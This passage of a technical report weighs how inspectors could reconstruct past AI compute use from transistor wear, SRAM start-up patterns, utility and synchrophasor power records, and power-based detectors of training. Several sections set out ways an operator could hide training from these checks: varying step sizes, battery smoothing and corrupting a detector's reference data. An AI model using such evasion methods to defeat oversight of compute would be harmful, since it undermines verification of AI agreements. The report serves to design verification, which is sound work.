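BTI is usually the largest effect. It speeds up with voltage, temperature and duty cycle, which is the share of the time a transistor spends under stress. It partly reverses when the stress stops, whereas hot-carrier damage is permanent and grows with the number of times a transistor switches. Electromigration depends strongly on current. In the standard formula, doubling the current density cuts a wire's median life to a quarter. The clearest sign of electromigration is a failed wire, but an examiner can infer little from it about how heavily the surviving wires were used.

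A higher threshold makes a transistor slower. *Aging-aware CPU Core Management for Embodied Carbon Amortization in Cloud LLM Inference* (2025) gives this formula for a processor's maximum frequency:

f = f₀ × [1 − ΔV / (V − V_th)]

Here f₀ is the frequency when new, V the supply voltage, V_th the threshold voltage and ΔV the rise in the threshold. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (Sarmadi, Surabhi et al., 2026) puts the rise at about 50 millivolts after ten years. With a 0.8-volt supply and an original threshold of 0.3 volts, that rise slows the chip by 10 per cent. Lowering the supply to 0.6 volts increases the slowdown to 17 per cent, so an inspector could make wear easier to detect by testing the chip at low voltage.

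### From wear to time

Engineers usually describe BTI with a formula of this form:

ΔV ≈ A · exp(−Ea/kT) · V^γ · (d·t)^n

T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, d is the duty cycle and t is the time in use. Ea and γ set how strongly ageing responds to temperature and voltage, and A depends on the manufacturing process. For the exponent n, *OptGM* (2025) uses about 0.25 and *NBTI in Nanoscale MOSFETs* (2014) reports a measured exponent of 1/6, so a value of 0.2 lies between the two.

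Such a small exponent means that most wear happens early. At n = 0.2, a chip reaches half its ten-year wear in the first four months. An inspector who wants to know the time has to turn the formula round:

d·t ≈ [ΔV / (A · exp(−Ea/kT) · V^γ)]^(1/n)

Raising the measured wear to the power 1/n magnifies any error in it. For small errors, the relative error in time is about 1/n times the relative error in wear, so at n = 0.2 a 5 per cent error in wear becomes about 25 per cent in time. The rule understates the effect of larger overestimates, so if an inspector overstates wear by 10 per cent, the estimated time is 61 per cent too long (1.1^5 = 1.61).

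| Wear overstated by | Time too long, n = 1/4 | Time too long, n = 1/5 | Time too long, n = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| 5% | 22% | 28% | 34% |
| 10% | 46% | 61% | 77% |
| 20% | 107% | 149% | 199% |

Measurement errors matter much less with graphite. A 1 per cent error in the measured boron ratio of the BEPO sample produces an error of less than half of 1 per cent in the estimated fluence, while a 1 per cent error in measured chip wear produces a 5 per cent error in the estimated time.

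Uncertainty about n adds to the problem. Suppose an inspector knows how much a certain type of chip wears in its first year and finds one with 1.38 times that wear. The chip has run for 3.6 years if n is 0.25, 5 years if n is 0.2, and 6.9 years if n is 1/6.

The estimated time also depends on the conditions of use, especially the voltage. *Silicon Dating* (Williams, Lind and colleagues, 2020) uses a voltage exponent of 3.5 and a time exponent of 0.25 for small processors made by Texas Instruments, so the estimated time depends on the fourteenth power of the voltage (3.5 / 0.25 = 14). If such a chip ran at a voltage 1 per cent higher than the inspector assumed, the estimated time would be 15 per cent too long. At 5 per cent higher, it would be almost double the true time.

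Use late in a chip's life is the hardest to detect. If an accelerator has already run for three years, another 90 days on a training run increases its total wear by only 1.6 per cent at n = 0.2.

### Recovery after the power goes off

BTI begins to reverse as soon as the voltage drops. Some of the trapped charge escapes, some of the damaged bonds heal, and the transistor speeds up again. Lanzieri and colleagues found that some experiments show complete recovery, while others suggest that part of the damage is permanent.

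Measurements in *NBTI in Nanoscale MOSFETs* show that recovery is roughly logarithmic in time, so a transistor recovers about as much between the first hour and the tenth as between the tenth and the hundredth. Lowering the voltage is enough to start recovery, even while the chip is on, according to *Modeling and Predicting Transistor Aging under Workload Dependency using Machine Learning* (Genssler, Barkam and colleagues, 2022).

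The wear an inspector measures therefore depends on what the chip was doing in its last hours and days, as well as on its whole history. If a tenth of the wear disappears between shutdown and inspection, an inspector who ignores this recovery will underestimate the chip's time in use by 41 per cent. The inspector could correct for this with a known shutdown date, but that date would normally come from the operator's records.

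### The speed of a new chip

Graphite starts with natural isotope ratios, which are nearly the same everywhere, but chips of the same model differ in speed when they leave the factory. This difference can be larger than the change in speed caused by years of wear.

The best evidence comes from the European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Germany. Its control system contains hundreds of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture. *Studying the Degradation of Propagation Delay on FPGAs at the European XFEL* (Lanzieri, Butkowski et al., 2024) reports tests on 298 of these chips after about seven years of use. The researchers temporarily loaded each chip with 100 ring oscillators, circuits that flip back and forth at a rate set by the speed of their transistors.

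Nobody had measured these FPGAs before installing them, so the team compared them with seven unused spares. At most positions on the chip, the used FPGAs were 3 to 5 per cent slower. But their oscillators ranged from 270 to 400 megahertz, partly because chips differ and partly because the wiring differs across each chip. Comparing the same position on every chip removes the wiring differences but not the variation between chips. Radiation from the machine also caused wear, since chips in more exposed places tended to be slower.

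Suppose new chips of some model typically differ from the model's average speed by 3 per cent, and seven years of use slows them by 4 per cent. After those seven years, a chip that started 3 per cent slow would seem to have lost 7 per cent. The formula with n = 0.2 would put its time in use at 16 times the true value, or more than a century.

Measuring the same chip twice avoids this problem. *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor* (Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested the XFEL's FPGAs during two shutdowns six months apart and found that the median oscillator had slowed by 0.05 per cent. The wear formula predicts almost the same slowing, 0.056 per cent, if the first seven years of use slowed the oscillators by 4 per cent and n = 0.2. Nearly a tenth of the oscillators had become faster, perhaps because a software change had moved activity to another part of the chip and let the previously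 used part recover.

One FPGA had been replaced between the two tests. The replacement was 11.24 per cent slower than the original, a difference more than 200 times as large as the effect of six months of ageing. It had been used at another facility, so some of the difference may have come from wear. The comparison still shows that an inspector can learn little from a chip without an earlier reading of it.

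A chip maker could take such a reading at the factory and have an outside party keep the record. The maker would need to do this for every accelerator, and it would be too late to do it for accelerators already in use.

### Odometers on the chip

Ring oscillators can also be a permanent part of a chip. Each consists of an odd number of inverters, small circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, connected in a loop. The signal can never settle, so it keeps circling at a frequency of

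f = 1 / (2·N·t_p)

where N is the number of inverters and t_p is the time a signal takes to pass through one. As the transistors age, t_p rises and the frequency falls. According to Juracy, Moreira and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Aging Monitors and Reconfiguration Techniques*, ring oscillators with counters are the most common ageing sensor in commercial chips.

A "silicon odometer" can solve the problem of the starting state by comparing two oscillators on the same chip. One runs with the rest of the chip and ages, while the other, the reference, stays off except during measurements. The circuit can measure the beat frequency, the rate at which the two signals drift in and out of step, without counting each oscillator separately. If the reference runs at 1,000 megahertz and the aged oscillator at 999, the beat frequency is 1 megahertz. If the aged oscillator then slows to 998, a change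 of 0.1 per cent, the beat frequency doubles to 2 megahertz.

Williams and colleagues cite systems of this kind, based on ring oscillators, that recognised used chips with more than 99 per cent accuracy after a month of moderate use, but they knew of no product that included hardware for this purpose. Some products do contain ageing sensors, however. Lanzieri and colleagues mention one in IBM's z196 processor that showed a noticeable slowdown in four systems over 500 days, although the sensor's readings were also affected by the systems' surroundings.

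An odometer records the stress on its own transistors, so what it measures depends on when the designer has it run. It would show hours of operation if its oscillator ran whenever the chip had power, and would come closer to showing compute if the oscillator ran only while the arithmetic units were working. A chip maker would have to build the odometer in before selling the chip, and the wear formula would still magnify the error in any reading.

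### Memory start-up patterns

*Silicon Dating* describes a method for recognising used chips that have no odometer. The method uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside a processor. Each SRAM cell stores a 0 or a 1 using two inverters that hold each other in place. When the power comes on, the inverter whose transistor has the lower threshold voltage usually switches first and sets the cell's value. Small manufacturing differences bias most cells strongly towards one value.

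BTI changes the value a cell tends to start up with. A cell that stores a 0 for a long time wears the transistor that keeps it at 0, which makes it more likely to start up as a 1. In the five small programs that Williams and colleagues studied, the average bit was a 1 only 22.7 per cent of the time. A memory that starts up with roughly equal numbers of 0s and 1s when new should therefore start up with more 1s as the chip ages.

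The team recorded 51 start-ups on each of 18 new Texas Instruments processors to learn what unused memory looks like. It then aged five more chips, each running a different program, for 156 hours at 80 degrees Celsius and well above their normal voltage. By the wear formula, one hour in these conditions equaled 280 hours of ordinary use, so the test represented about five years. The team then applied the measured changes to simulated chips and tried to distinguish 1,000 used ones from 1,000 new ones.

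| Equivalent time in use | Correctly sorted, software unknown | Correctly sorted, software known |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 months | 72.9% | 82.8% |
| 5 years | 84.1% | 92.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so even after five years the method's accuracy was only about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect when the software was unknown. These figures are for sorting chips into new and used. The study did not estimate how long any chip had run. Its results suggest that this would be difficult, because more than 60 per cent of the change over five years happened within the first 4.6 months, as the wear formula predicts at n = 0.2.

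Most of the used chips were also simulated, from measurements on only five real ones. The ages come from the same formula an inspector would be trying to test, so chips that had really spent five years in service might look different.

Recovery during six weeks without power lowered the method's accuracy by only about 7 percentage points. A cheating owner could lower it further by ageing the less worn transistors until the two sides matched. The team estimates that masking five years of use this way would take seven days per chip if the owner could raise the memory's voltage directly. But many chips regulate that voltage internally, and reversing five years of wear on one such model would take about 2.8 years at its highest permitted temperature.

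The method needs memory cells that hold the same value most of the time. When the memory held English text, which has a more even mix of ones and zeros, the best accuracy fell to 69.7 per cent. An accelerator's on-chip memory constantly receives new numbers during training, so its cells may wear almost evenly. A long training run could then leave less of a pattern than a simple controller would show after years of doing the same small task.

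### Recovering earlier data from an FPGA

Wear can sometimes reveal what a chip was working on. *Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) showed this on FPGAs that Amazon rents out in its cloud. Amazon erases the data on each FPGA between customers, but this doesn't undo the wear.

The team chose 64 connections inside the chip and held each at a random 0 or 1 for 200 hours. A 0 wears different transistors from a 1, so a connection's delay afterwards depends on which value it held. The team measured the delays by sending pulses through the connections and recording how far each pulse travelled in a fixed time.

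On a new FPGA in an oven at 60 degrees, signals took 10,000 picoseconds to cross the longest connections, and this time shifted by 10 to 11 picoseconds, in opposite directions for 0s and 1s. On a rented FPGA that may have been up to four years old, the shift was at most 2 picoseconds, which was still enough to tell 0s from 1s. In a further test, the team began measuring only after the 200 hours were over, as the next customer would have to, and could identify the earlier values from how the connections recovered over 25 hours.

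The traces did not last. In the oven experiment, the team reversed all the values after 200 hours. Connections that had held a 1 then returned to their original state within 30 to 50 hours, while those that had held a 0 took more than 200 hours.

The experiment suggests that inspectors could detect very slight wear, but that the wear may reveal little about past computing. The attacker recovered a deleted secret from a timing change of a few picoseconds, but only because the secret had stayed in the same place for days and the attacker knew where to look. During training, by contrast, new numbers move through the same circuits billions of times a second. The method also shows which value a connection held but not how busy the chip was, since a connection could carry a 1 for 200 hours in either a busy chip or an idle one.

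### Memory, storage and counters

The transistors in an accelerator's main memory, which is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), also age. *Sustainable Processing-in-DRAM Integration and Replacement for Transformer Inference Servers* (2026) assumes that ageing lengthens the working time of DRAM by 11.5 per cent a year, compared with 6 per cent for processors. It applies the same rates to every workload, which is reasonable for planning replacements but cannot help an inspector tell one history of use from another.

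Solid-state drives are closer to having an odometer. They store data in flash memory cells, and each cycle of erasing and rewriting a cell slightly damages its insulating layer, so the damage depends on how much data the drive has written. Training programs regularly save a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, so that a failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. A program that saves a 10-terabyte checkpoint every hour for 90 days writes 21.6 petabytes to its drives.

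That total gives the number of checkpoints multiplied by their size, but it doesn't show how many operations the accelerators did between checkpoints. The same drives may also have stored training data or served other customers, and an operator can remove the drives in minutes.

Drives and accelerators also record their own use in counters, which are much easier to read than physical wear. However, whoever controls the device's internal software may be able to change these records.

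| Evidence | Kind | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Slower transistors | Physical | Time under voltage and heat |
| SRAM start-up pattern | Physical | Which values the cells held longest |
| Worn flash cells | Physical | Number of erase-and-write cycles |
| A drive's count of data written and hours powered | Editable record | Use of the drive |
| A GPU's count of memory errors and disabled memory rows | Editable record of physical faults | Faults in the memory |

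Physical evidence can expose a false record. If a drive's counter shows little use but its cells are badly worn, somebody has probably reset the counter. If the counter matches the wear, that supports the drive's recorded history but doesn't show what the accelerators beside it computed.

### Wear in AI accelerators

*Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates how a 256 by 256 grid of multipliers for running neural networks, the kind of circuit central to Google's TPUs, would age over ten years. In the simulation, the chip raises its own voltage to compensate for slower transistors, as some chips do.

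At a constant 0.90 volts, the threshold of the p-type transistors rose by 73.1 millivolts. When the chip increased its voltage step by step to 1.02 volts, the threshold rose by 105.3 millivolts, because higher voltage also speeds up ageing. BTI accounted for 54.9 millivolts in the first case and 81.6 in the second. An inspector who measured the higher BTI figure, assumed a constant voltage and applied the formula with n = 0.2 would conclude that the chip had run for 72 years instead of ten.

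The chip's voltage policy can depend on its software. Neural networks tolerate some arithmetic errors, so Xie and colleagues tried letting the chip make a few before raising its voltage. For most parts of the language model they tested, the chip then never had to raise the voltage, and the wear stayed at 73.1 millivolts. Two accelerators could therefore show very different wear after running for the same ten years.

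The simulation also shows why BTI is a poor measure of work. While the circuit ran a neural network, most transistors on a typical slow path spent 40 to 60 per cent of the time under stress. An idle circuit at the same voltage and temperature could be under as much stress on average, since one transistor in each pair is always on.

Idle circuits can even age faster than busy ones. *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients* (Grinshpun, Ramadan and Gabbay, 2026) explains that chips often save power by stopping the clock in unused areas, which leaves the transistors there under constant voltage. In the paper's simulation of two connected parts of a 16-nanometre chip, one 15 degrees hotter than the other, uneven ageing made signals between them arrive up to 41.5 picoseconds late. Reducing the cooler part's duty cycle from 50 to 10 per cent changed the delay by only 1.3 picoseconds,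 in the direction expected if the quieter part had aged more. Cooling both parts by 20 degrees changed it by 9 picoseconds.

This matters for the 100-megawatt site that runs for 90 days at either 20 or 40 per cent utilisation. The chips are switched on for the same length of time in both cases, so their BTI would differ mainly because the chips at 40 per cent draw more power and run somewhat hotter. If an accelerator is normally 40 degrees hotter than its coolant, a fifth less power would make it 8 degrees cooler. Making the coolant 8 degrees colder would have the same effect on the wear, without any change in the amount of computing.

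Hot-carrier damage is a more promising measure because it depends on switching and doesn't recover. In Xie and colleagues' simulation, it caused 18.2 of the 73.1 millivolts in the p-type transistors and all 46.1 millivolts in the n-type transistors, where the team considered BTI too small to include. An inspector who could measure n-type transistors separately might get a rough record of how often they had switched.

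The same amount of compute can still involve different amounts of switching, because the number of transistors that switch in a multiplication depends on the numbers involved and how many bits each has. A 4-bit operation and a 16-bit operation therefore leave different amounts of damage. Hot-carrier damage also varies with voltage and temperature. The dummy calculations that Meta runs to steady its power demand would wear the transistors as real ones do.

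### Sampling thousands of chips

An inspector at a large data center can test tens of thousands of accelerators, and averaging the measurements reduces the error from random differences between chips. With N chips, this error falls by a factor of √N, so 100 chips reduce it to a tenth and 10,000 to a hundredth.

Averaging over many chips can deal with differences in starting speed if the inspector also has enough unused chips. In the earlier example, new chips vary by 3 per cent and use has slowed them by 4 per cent. Testing 1,000 used chips gives their average speed to within about 0.1 percentage points. But with only seven unused chips for comparison, as at the XFEL, the average for new chips is uncertain by 1.1 points, or 28 per cent of the slowdown. Overestimating the slowdown by that much makes the estimated time of use 3.5 times too long. With 1,000 unused chips, the corresponding error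 in time falls to about 18 per cent.

The unused chips must also come from the same production batches as the used ones. A change at the factory could make one year's chips slightly faster than the next year's, and the inspector might mistake the difference for wear.

Some errors, including any error in n, affect every chip equally. If the inspector's figures for voltage, temperature or the factory constant A make wear appear 5 per cent too high, the estimated time will be about 25 per cent too long whether the sample contains ten chips or 50,000. Error in the titanium cross-section limits graphite inspectors in a similar way, but their calculation doesn't multiply it by five.

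### How chip wear compares with graphite

Chip wear does not fully meet any of the five conditions for a good trace. It accumulates, but part of it fades. Its starting state varies from chip to chip, and arithmetic is only one of its several causes.

Data centers also replace their chips, whereas a reactor keeps its graphite for life. Epoch AI examined five designs of AI chip, starting with NVIDIA's V100, and found that developers stopped using them for the largest training runs a median of 3.9 years after release (range 2.3 to 4.5 years). Chips often go on to do other work, which adds wear unrelated to the original training. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (Babu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that one failed GPU can force a whole training job to restart, which gives operators a reason to remove weak chips early. The remaining chips would then be an unrepresentative sample. A count of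 the chips a country obtained could reveal that some were missing, but it could not replace the evidence from their wear.

The remaining condition is a known law that converts the trace into output. The wear formula gives only time under stress, and its constants are secret. Genssler and colleagues explain that chip factories don't share their detailed ageing models even with the companies that design the chips, because the parameters would reveal the factories' materials and methods. They propose that the factory train a machine-learning model to imitate its secret one and release only the imitation. In tests, the average error was as low as 1.7 per cent, which would add about 8.5 per cent to the error in time at n = 0.2. Inspectors could use such a model, but they would still need the chip's voltage and temperature history, which is in the operator's logs.

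Even if inspectors could estimate running time perfectly, the owner could still claim that the chips had spent that time on inference. Wear would be more useful for detecting a false claim that chips had never been used. Suppose a state declares that 10,000 accelerators have been in storage since it bought them. If inspectors checked 100 of them with a test as accurate as the one in *Silicon Dating* with known software, they would expect it to label about 8 as used if the declaration were true and about 92 if all the chips had run for years. These results are so far apart that even a much less accurate test could distinguish the two cases, provided its errors were independent from chip to chip.

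Somebody would first have to develop the test on accelerators with known histories. The comparison chips would need the same factory testing as the suspect ones, because wear builds up quickly at the start. At n = 0.2, and before any recovery, one day under normal operating conditions causes almost a fifth as much wear as ten years.

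## Electricity records and the wear of power equipment

Wear gives only a rough idea of how long a chip has run. A data center's electricity also passes through meters, some of which belong to organisations other than the data center's owner. Nuclear inspectors have used electricity records before, when the IAEA obtained those of South Africa's pilot enrichment plant. An AI inspector could ask for a data center's load record, which lists the power it drew over time, and check it against wear in the transformers and generators that supplied it.

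No published proposal appears to use old utility records or worn transformers to reconstruct past computing. The idea that they could be used this way is inferred from grid engineering and from recent tests on simulated or freshly recorded power data. Baker and colleagues recommend installing power meters and other sensors in AI data centers, but these could measure only what happens after they are installed.

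### Who keeps records of a data center's power use

Practice differs between countries and companies, but the following arrangements are typical.

| Holder | What it records | How finely | How long it keeps the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center operator | Power of chips, racks and cooling | Every few seconds or faster | As long as it chooses |
| Local utility | Energy used, for billing | Every 5 to 60 minutes | Several years |
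| Grid operator's control room | Power at each substation | Every 1 to 4 seconds | Months to years |
| Grid operator's synchrophasors | Voltage, current and frequency | 30 or 60 times a second | Days to years |
| Fuel supplier | Gas flow or tanker deliveries | Every hour, day or delivery | Several years |
| Neighbouring grid | Flow across the border, grid frequency | From minutes to fractions of a second | Days to years |

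Synchrophasors are time-stamped readings from grid monitors called phasor measurement units. According to *Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data* (2026), these monitors are already widely available where large facilities join the grid. The readings may not last, because North American reliability rules require grid companies to keep such recordings retrievable for only ten days. Some companies keep them much longer. For example, Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, describes a record about a year long at Dominion, a Virginia utility.

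Storage is cheap enough to keep every power reading. Thirty readings a second, at eight bytes each, take up about 7.6 gigabytes a year. A government that wanted future inspectors to have this evidence could order its grid companies now to stop deleting it.

Most of the organizations that hold these records answer to the state under inspection. In China, for example, state-owned companies run almost the whole grid. A convincing forgery would still take more people than an operator could supply alone, because the bills, control-room data and synchrophasor measurements would have to agree with one another and with the totals for the surrounding network. Fetter similarly compared reactor logs with the records of mines and fuel factories.

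Only foreign fuel suppliers and neighbouring grids are clearly outside the state's control. A neighbour meters the electricity that crosses the border, but that flow depends on supply and demand across the whole country. Countries that share an alternating-current network also share its frequency, which rises when a large load disappears. Cheerla reports that on 22 July 2026 about 3,800 megawatts of data center load in the eastern United States switched to backup supply after a power line fault, and the frequency reached 60.092 hertz instead of the normal 60. If the lost load caused the whole rise, losing a 100-megawatt site would raise the frequency by about 0.0024 hertz, which is smaller than a large grid's ordinary fluctuations. A neighbour could notice the sudden loss of thousands of megawatts, but not the daily operation of one data center.

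### Power generated on site

If a site needs 100 megawatts and its own gas turbines supply 60, the utility's meter records only 40. A site with no grid connection has no utility meter, so fuel becomes the best outside evidence. The 100-megawatt example site uses 216 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. Generators that turn 40 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity would need about 51 million cubic metres of natural gas or 54 million litres of diesel to produce that much. The diesel would take about 20 tanker loads a day.

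Pipeline companies meter gas for billing, which gives a total but not the second-by-second pattern of use. The total also gives only a rough estimate of the electricity generated, because small turbines convert about 35 per cent of the fuel's energy, while large plants that reuse their exhaust heat convert about 60 per cent. The same amount of gas could therefore produce 1.7 times as much electricity in one as in the other. An inspector who knows the generator model can narrow this range. Fuel records are less useful for nuclear reactors, which need new fuel only every year or two, and don't exist for solar panels, wind turbines and dams, which need none.

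Backup supply also creates gaps in the grid's record. During the July 2026 event, the data centers switched to batteries and generators, and their load disappeared from the grid. Cheerla points out that a facility that has moved to backup supply can look identical, from the connection point, to one that has reduced its workload. Facilities that switch to generators typically stay on them for at least 20 to 30 minutes. A half-hour gap matters little in a 90-day training run, but an operator could deliberately run its generators for longer. Fuel deliveries would then be the main outside evidence that the computing had continued.

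### How total energy limits compute

Every operation uses energy, so a meter reading sets an upper limit on compute. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an NVIDIA A100. Energy use varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format, 1.88 with the values in the calculation, and only 1.04 with where the chip fetched those values from.

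About 180 gigawatt-hours reach the computing equipment at the example site. At 0.786 picojoules per operation, that is enough for 8.2 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the 1.9 × 10^26 in the original calculation. The 0.786-picojoule figure comes from multiplying 8-bit zeros, which is useless work. Newer chips need less energy per operation, so the upper limit on operations depends on which chips the site held. This limit is most useful for clearing a site of suspicion. For example, a data center that used 1 gigawatt-hour in 90 days could have done fewer than 5 × 10^24 operations on A100s.

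The limit is much weaker when the site has declared a large amount of legitimate work. Kimpson and colleagues consider an operator that declares work filling a share h of the chip's capacity. The inspector must allow for the possibility that this work was expensive per operation. The operator actually runs it cheaply and spends the saved energy on hidden work. That hidden work, as a fraction of the chip's full capacity for 16-bit numbers, must stay below two limits:

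energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = (1 − h) × 2

Each declared 16-bit operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and a hidden 8-bit operation uses at least 0.51. The 0.26 reflects uncertainty about the chip's overhead, which the team put between 59.8 and 101 watts. The time limit includes a factor of 2 because an A100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit.

The limits meet at h = 0.42, where both allow hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. This worst case assumes that the operator achieves the most favourable value of every quantity at once, which may be impossible. The team constructed a schedule to match the expected energy, and it hid work equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity. The same fraction at the example site would be about 1.9 × 10^26 hidden operations, as much as the site's entire output at 40 per cent utilisation.

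Giving the inspector further powers, including the ability to re-run the declared work at an observed operating point, reduced the limit from 1.16 to 0.059. But an inspector with only an old meter record cannot observe the clock speed and voltage at which the chips ran. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which the inspector cannot confirm from the meter. The measurements come from single A100s, so the exact fractions will differ on other hardware.

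### The rhythm of a training run

A load record shows how power use changed over time as well as the total. In most large training runs, as at Meta's site, the chips pause together to exchange data, so their power rises and falls with each step. Inference serves many users whose requests arrive at different times, so its power varies less regularly.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large training jobs on NVIDIA's H100, in which power swings repeated at intervals of one second to tens of seconds. Estimates of their depth vary widely. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) used published measurements to build a model in which power falls by about 30 per cent between bursts of calculation. *EasyRider* (2026) gives a figure of 80 to 95 per cent for large clusters. The depth probably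 depends on how much of the data exchange the software can do while the chips are calculating.

Grid monitors have recorded patterns like these. In Dominion's yearlong record, engineers found a load that rose and fell at about 0.40 hertz, or once every 2.5 seconds. They first took it for a grid stability problem, but the long record showed that it came from the data centers' workload. This is the best available evidence that archived synchrophasor data can preserve traces of computing, but nobody appears to have matched the pattern to a particular training run.

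A regular pulse can also come from equipment rather than training. Dominion recorded another oscillation, at 14.7 to 14.8 hertz, that lasted about two hours, and the facility's owner traced it to the input circuits of its backup power units. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a single A100's own power control produces a pulse between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz, a range that includes Dominion's 0.40. However, the controllers on separate chips don't pulse in step, so their combined swing grows only with the square root of the number of chips. Across 100,000 chips, it would be about 316 times the swing of one chip, compared with 100,000 times for a synchronised training job. A strong pulse across a whole facility is therefore more likely to come from coordinated work.

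Swings in power demand can also be visible far from their source if they match one of the grid's natural frequencies. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) shows how the effect depends on where the data center connects. A neighbouring country might then detect an oscillation, but its size would depend on the properties of the grid as well as the size of the cluster.

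### Detecting training at the facility's meter

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a facility's power meter to test whether its readings could distinguish training from inference. Their method divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for a pulse between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz that persists while its frequency slowly drifts. When the operator made no attempt to hide training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

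The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Billing data is therefore useless for this purpose, and control-room data can capture only the slower cycles, such as Dominion's. Synchrophasors are fast enough, so an inspector's chance of finding an old training run may depend on whether a grid company kept their data for longer than ten days.

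A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per recording would also produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. The team combined the results over a day, which lowered the chance of wrongly flagging a site to about 0.1 per cent.

They then tested eight ways of disguising training. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each step, which in its strongest form hid 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings. A full day's data still exposed 87 per cent of these runs, but longer records would not catch them all, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence of training did not grow however long the observation lasted. The disguise also made learning less efficient, requiring 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result in a test on a small language model.

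Some workloads that don't produce a trained model also set off the detector. A program that sent inference requests at regular intervals looked like training in at least 97 per cent of recordings, as did one that went through every step of training and then discarded the result. Conversely, reinforcement learning may look partly like inference, because the model spends much of its training time generating answers.

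A run divided among several sites might reveal itself through the similarity of their loads. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose an index of how far several substations move together. If N substations vary equally and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the index is

(1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N

The method's measure of synchrony is 0.33 for three independent substations, 0.67 for a correlation of 0.5, and 1 for perfect agreement. It uses the one-second data that control rooms already collect. In a simulated grid with three data centers, the method separated synchronised from ordinary periods well. It has not been tested on real substations, where weather and daily routines also make loads move together.

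### Tests closer to the chip

Measurements near the chip are more accurate, but few will exist for past years. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs report about themselves, including power and temperature. These readings need no extra equipment, so an operator may have kept years of them, but the files are under the operator's control.

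An outside probe avoids that weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current while it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power draw dips briefly when it updates the model's parameters. The disguise that was hardest to detect combined inference with training that updates only a small part of the model. A detector trained only on undisguised work caught it 30 to 74 per cent of the time, and one trained on the other disguises caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised the second detector's rate to at least 98 per cent.

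Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work to flag anything different. It caught all 188 short training episodes hidden among inference on the test day, with a median delay of 3 seconds. But adding 18 five-second pieces of training to the 340 reference pieces that set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero, without raising any alarm on honest work. Old grid data could have the same problem, because an inspector who used an operator's past load to learn what inference looks like could include training that the operator had hidden there.

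| Test | Measurement | Result without disguise | Weakest result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | GPU's own readings, once a second | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 43% against the hardest disguise |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one GPU, 10 million readings a second | 97% accuracy | 30% against the hardest disguise, with a detector trained on no disguises |
| Kimpson | Probe on one GPU, 200,000 readings a second | At least 99.9% detected, under 1% false alarms | Near 0% with a corrupted reference |
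| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter, 20 readings a second | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute recordings |

None of these tests used a real facility's meter during a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded in 2024 that classifying work by its power use would probably be difficult against a determined state. Newer results on detection are more encouraging, but a detected pulse gives only the dates of a run. To estimate the amount of compute, an inspector still has to rely on total energy, which sets only a loose limit.

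### Smoothing the load

The signal may weaken even if nobody tries to hide it, because utilities have begun to restrict large power swings. Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, allows no more than 10 megawatts of variation in any narrow frequency band between 0.1 and 5 hertz, and 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 hertz. *Comparative Analysis of Large Load Interconnection Requirements Across U.S. Transmission Entities* (2026) describes how the utility checks this from ten-second samples at the connection point. If the example site's computing equipment drew 30 per cent less power between bursts, as in Ko and Zhu's model, the swing would be about 25 megawatts. The site would probably exceed the limit and have to smooth its load.

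Such rules give utilities a reason to install faster recorders, which would help an inspector, but they also encourage operators to remove the pattern the inspector wants to find. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists methods including software changes, smoothing in the GPU and energy storage in the racks. Meta already uses one such method, dummy calculations. A large enough battery could make the load appear flat at the meter. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing another meter on the battery, because it would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. That would work for future runs but cannot recover a pattern that an old meter never recorded.

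Slower patterns in power use might remain visible after moderate smoothing. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study in which training left about 3 per cent of the available power capacity unused at its peaks, compared with 21 per cent for inference. Old records of peak power might show such a difference, although an operator could remove it by capping the chips' power.

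### How heat ages a transformer

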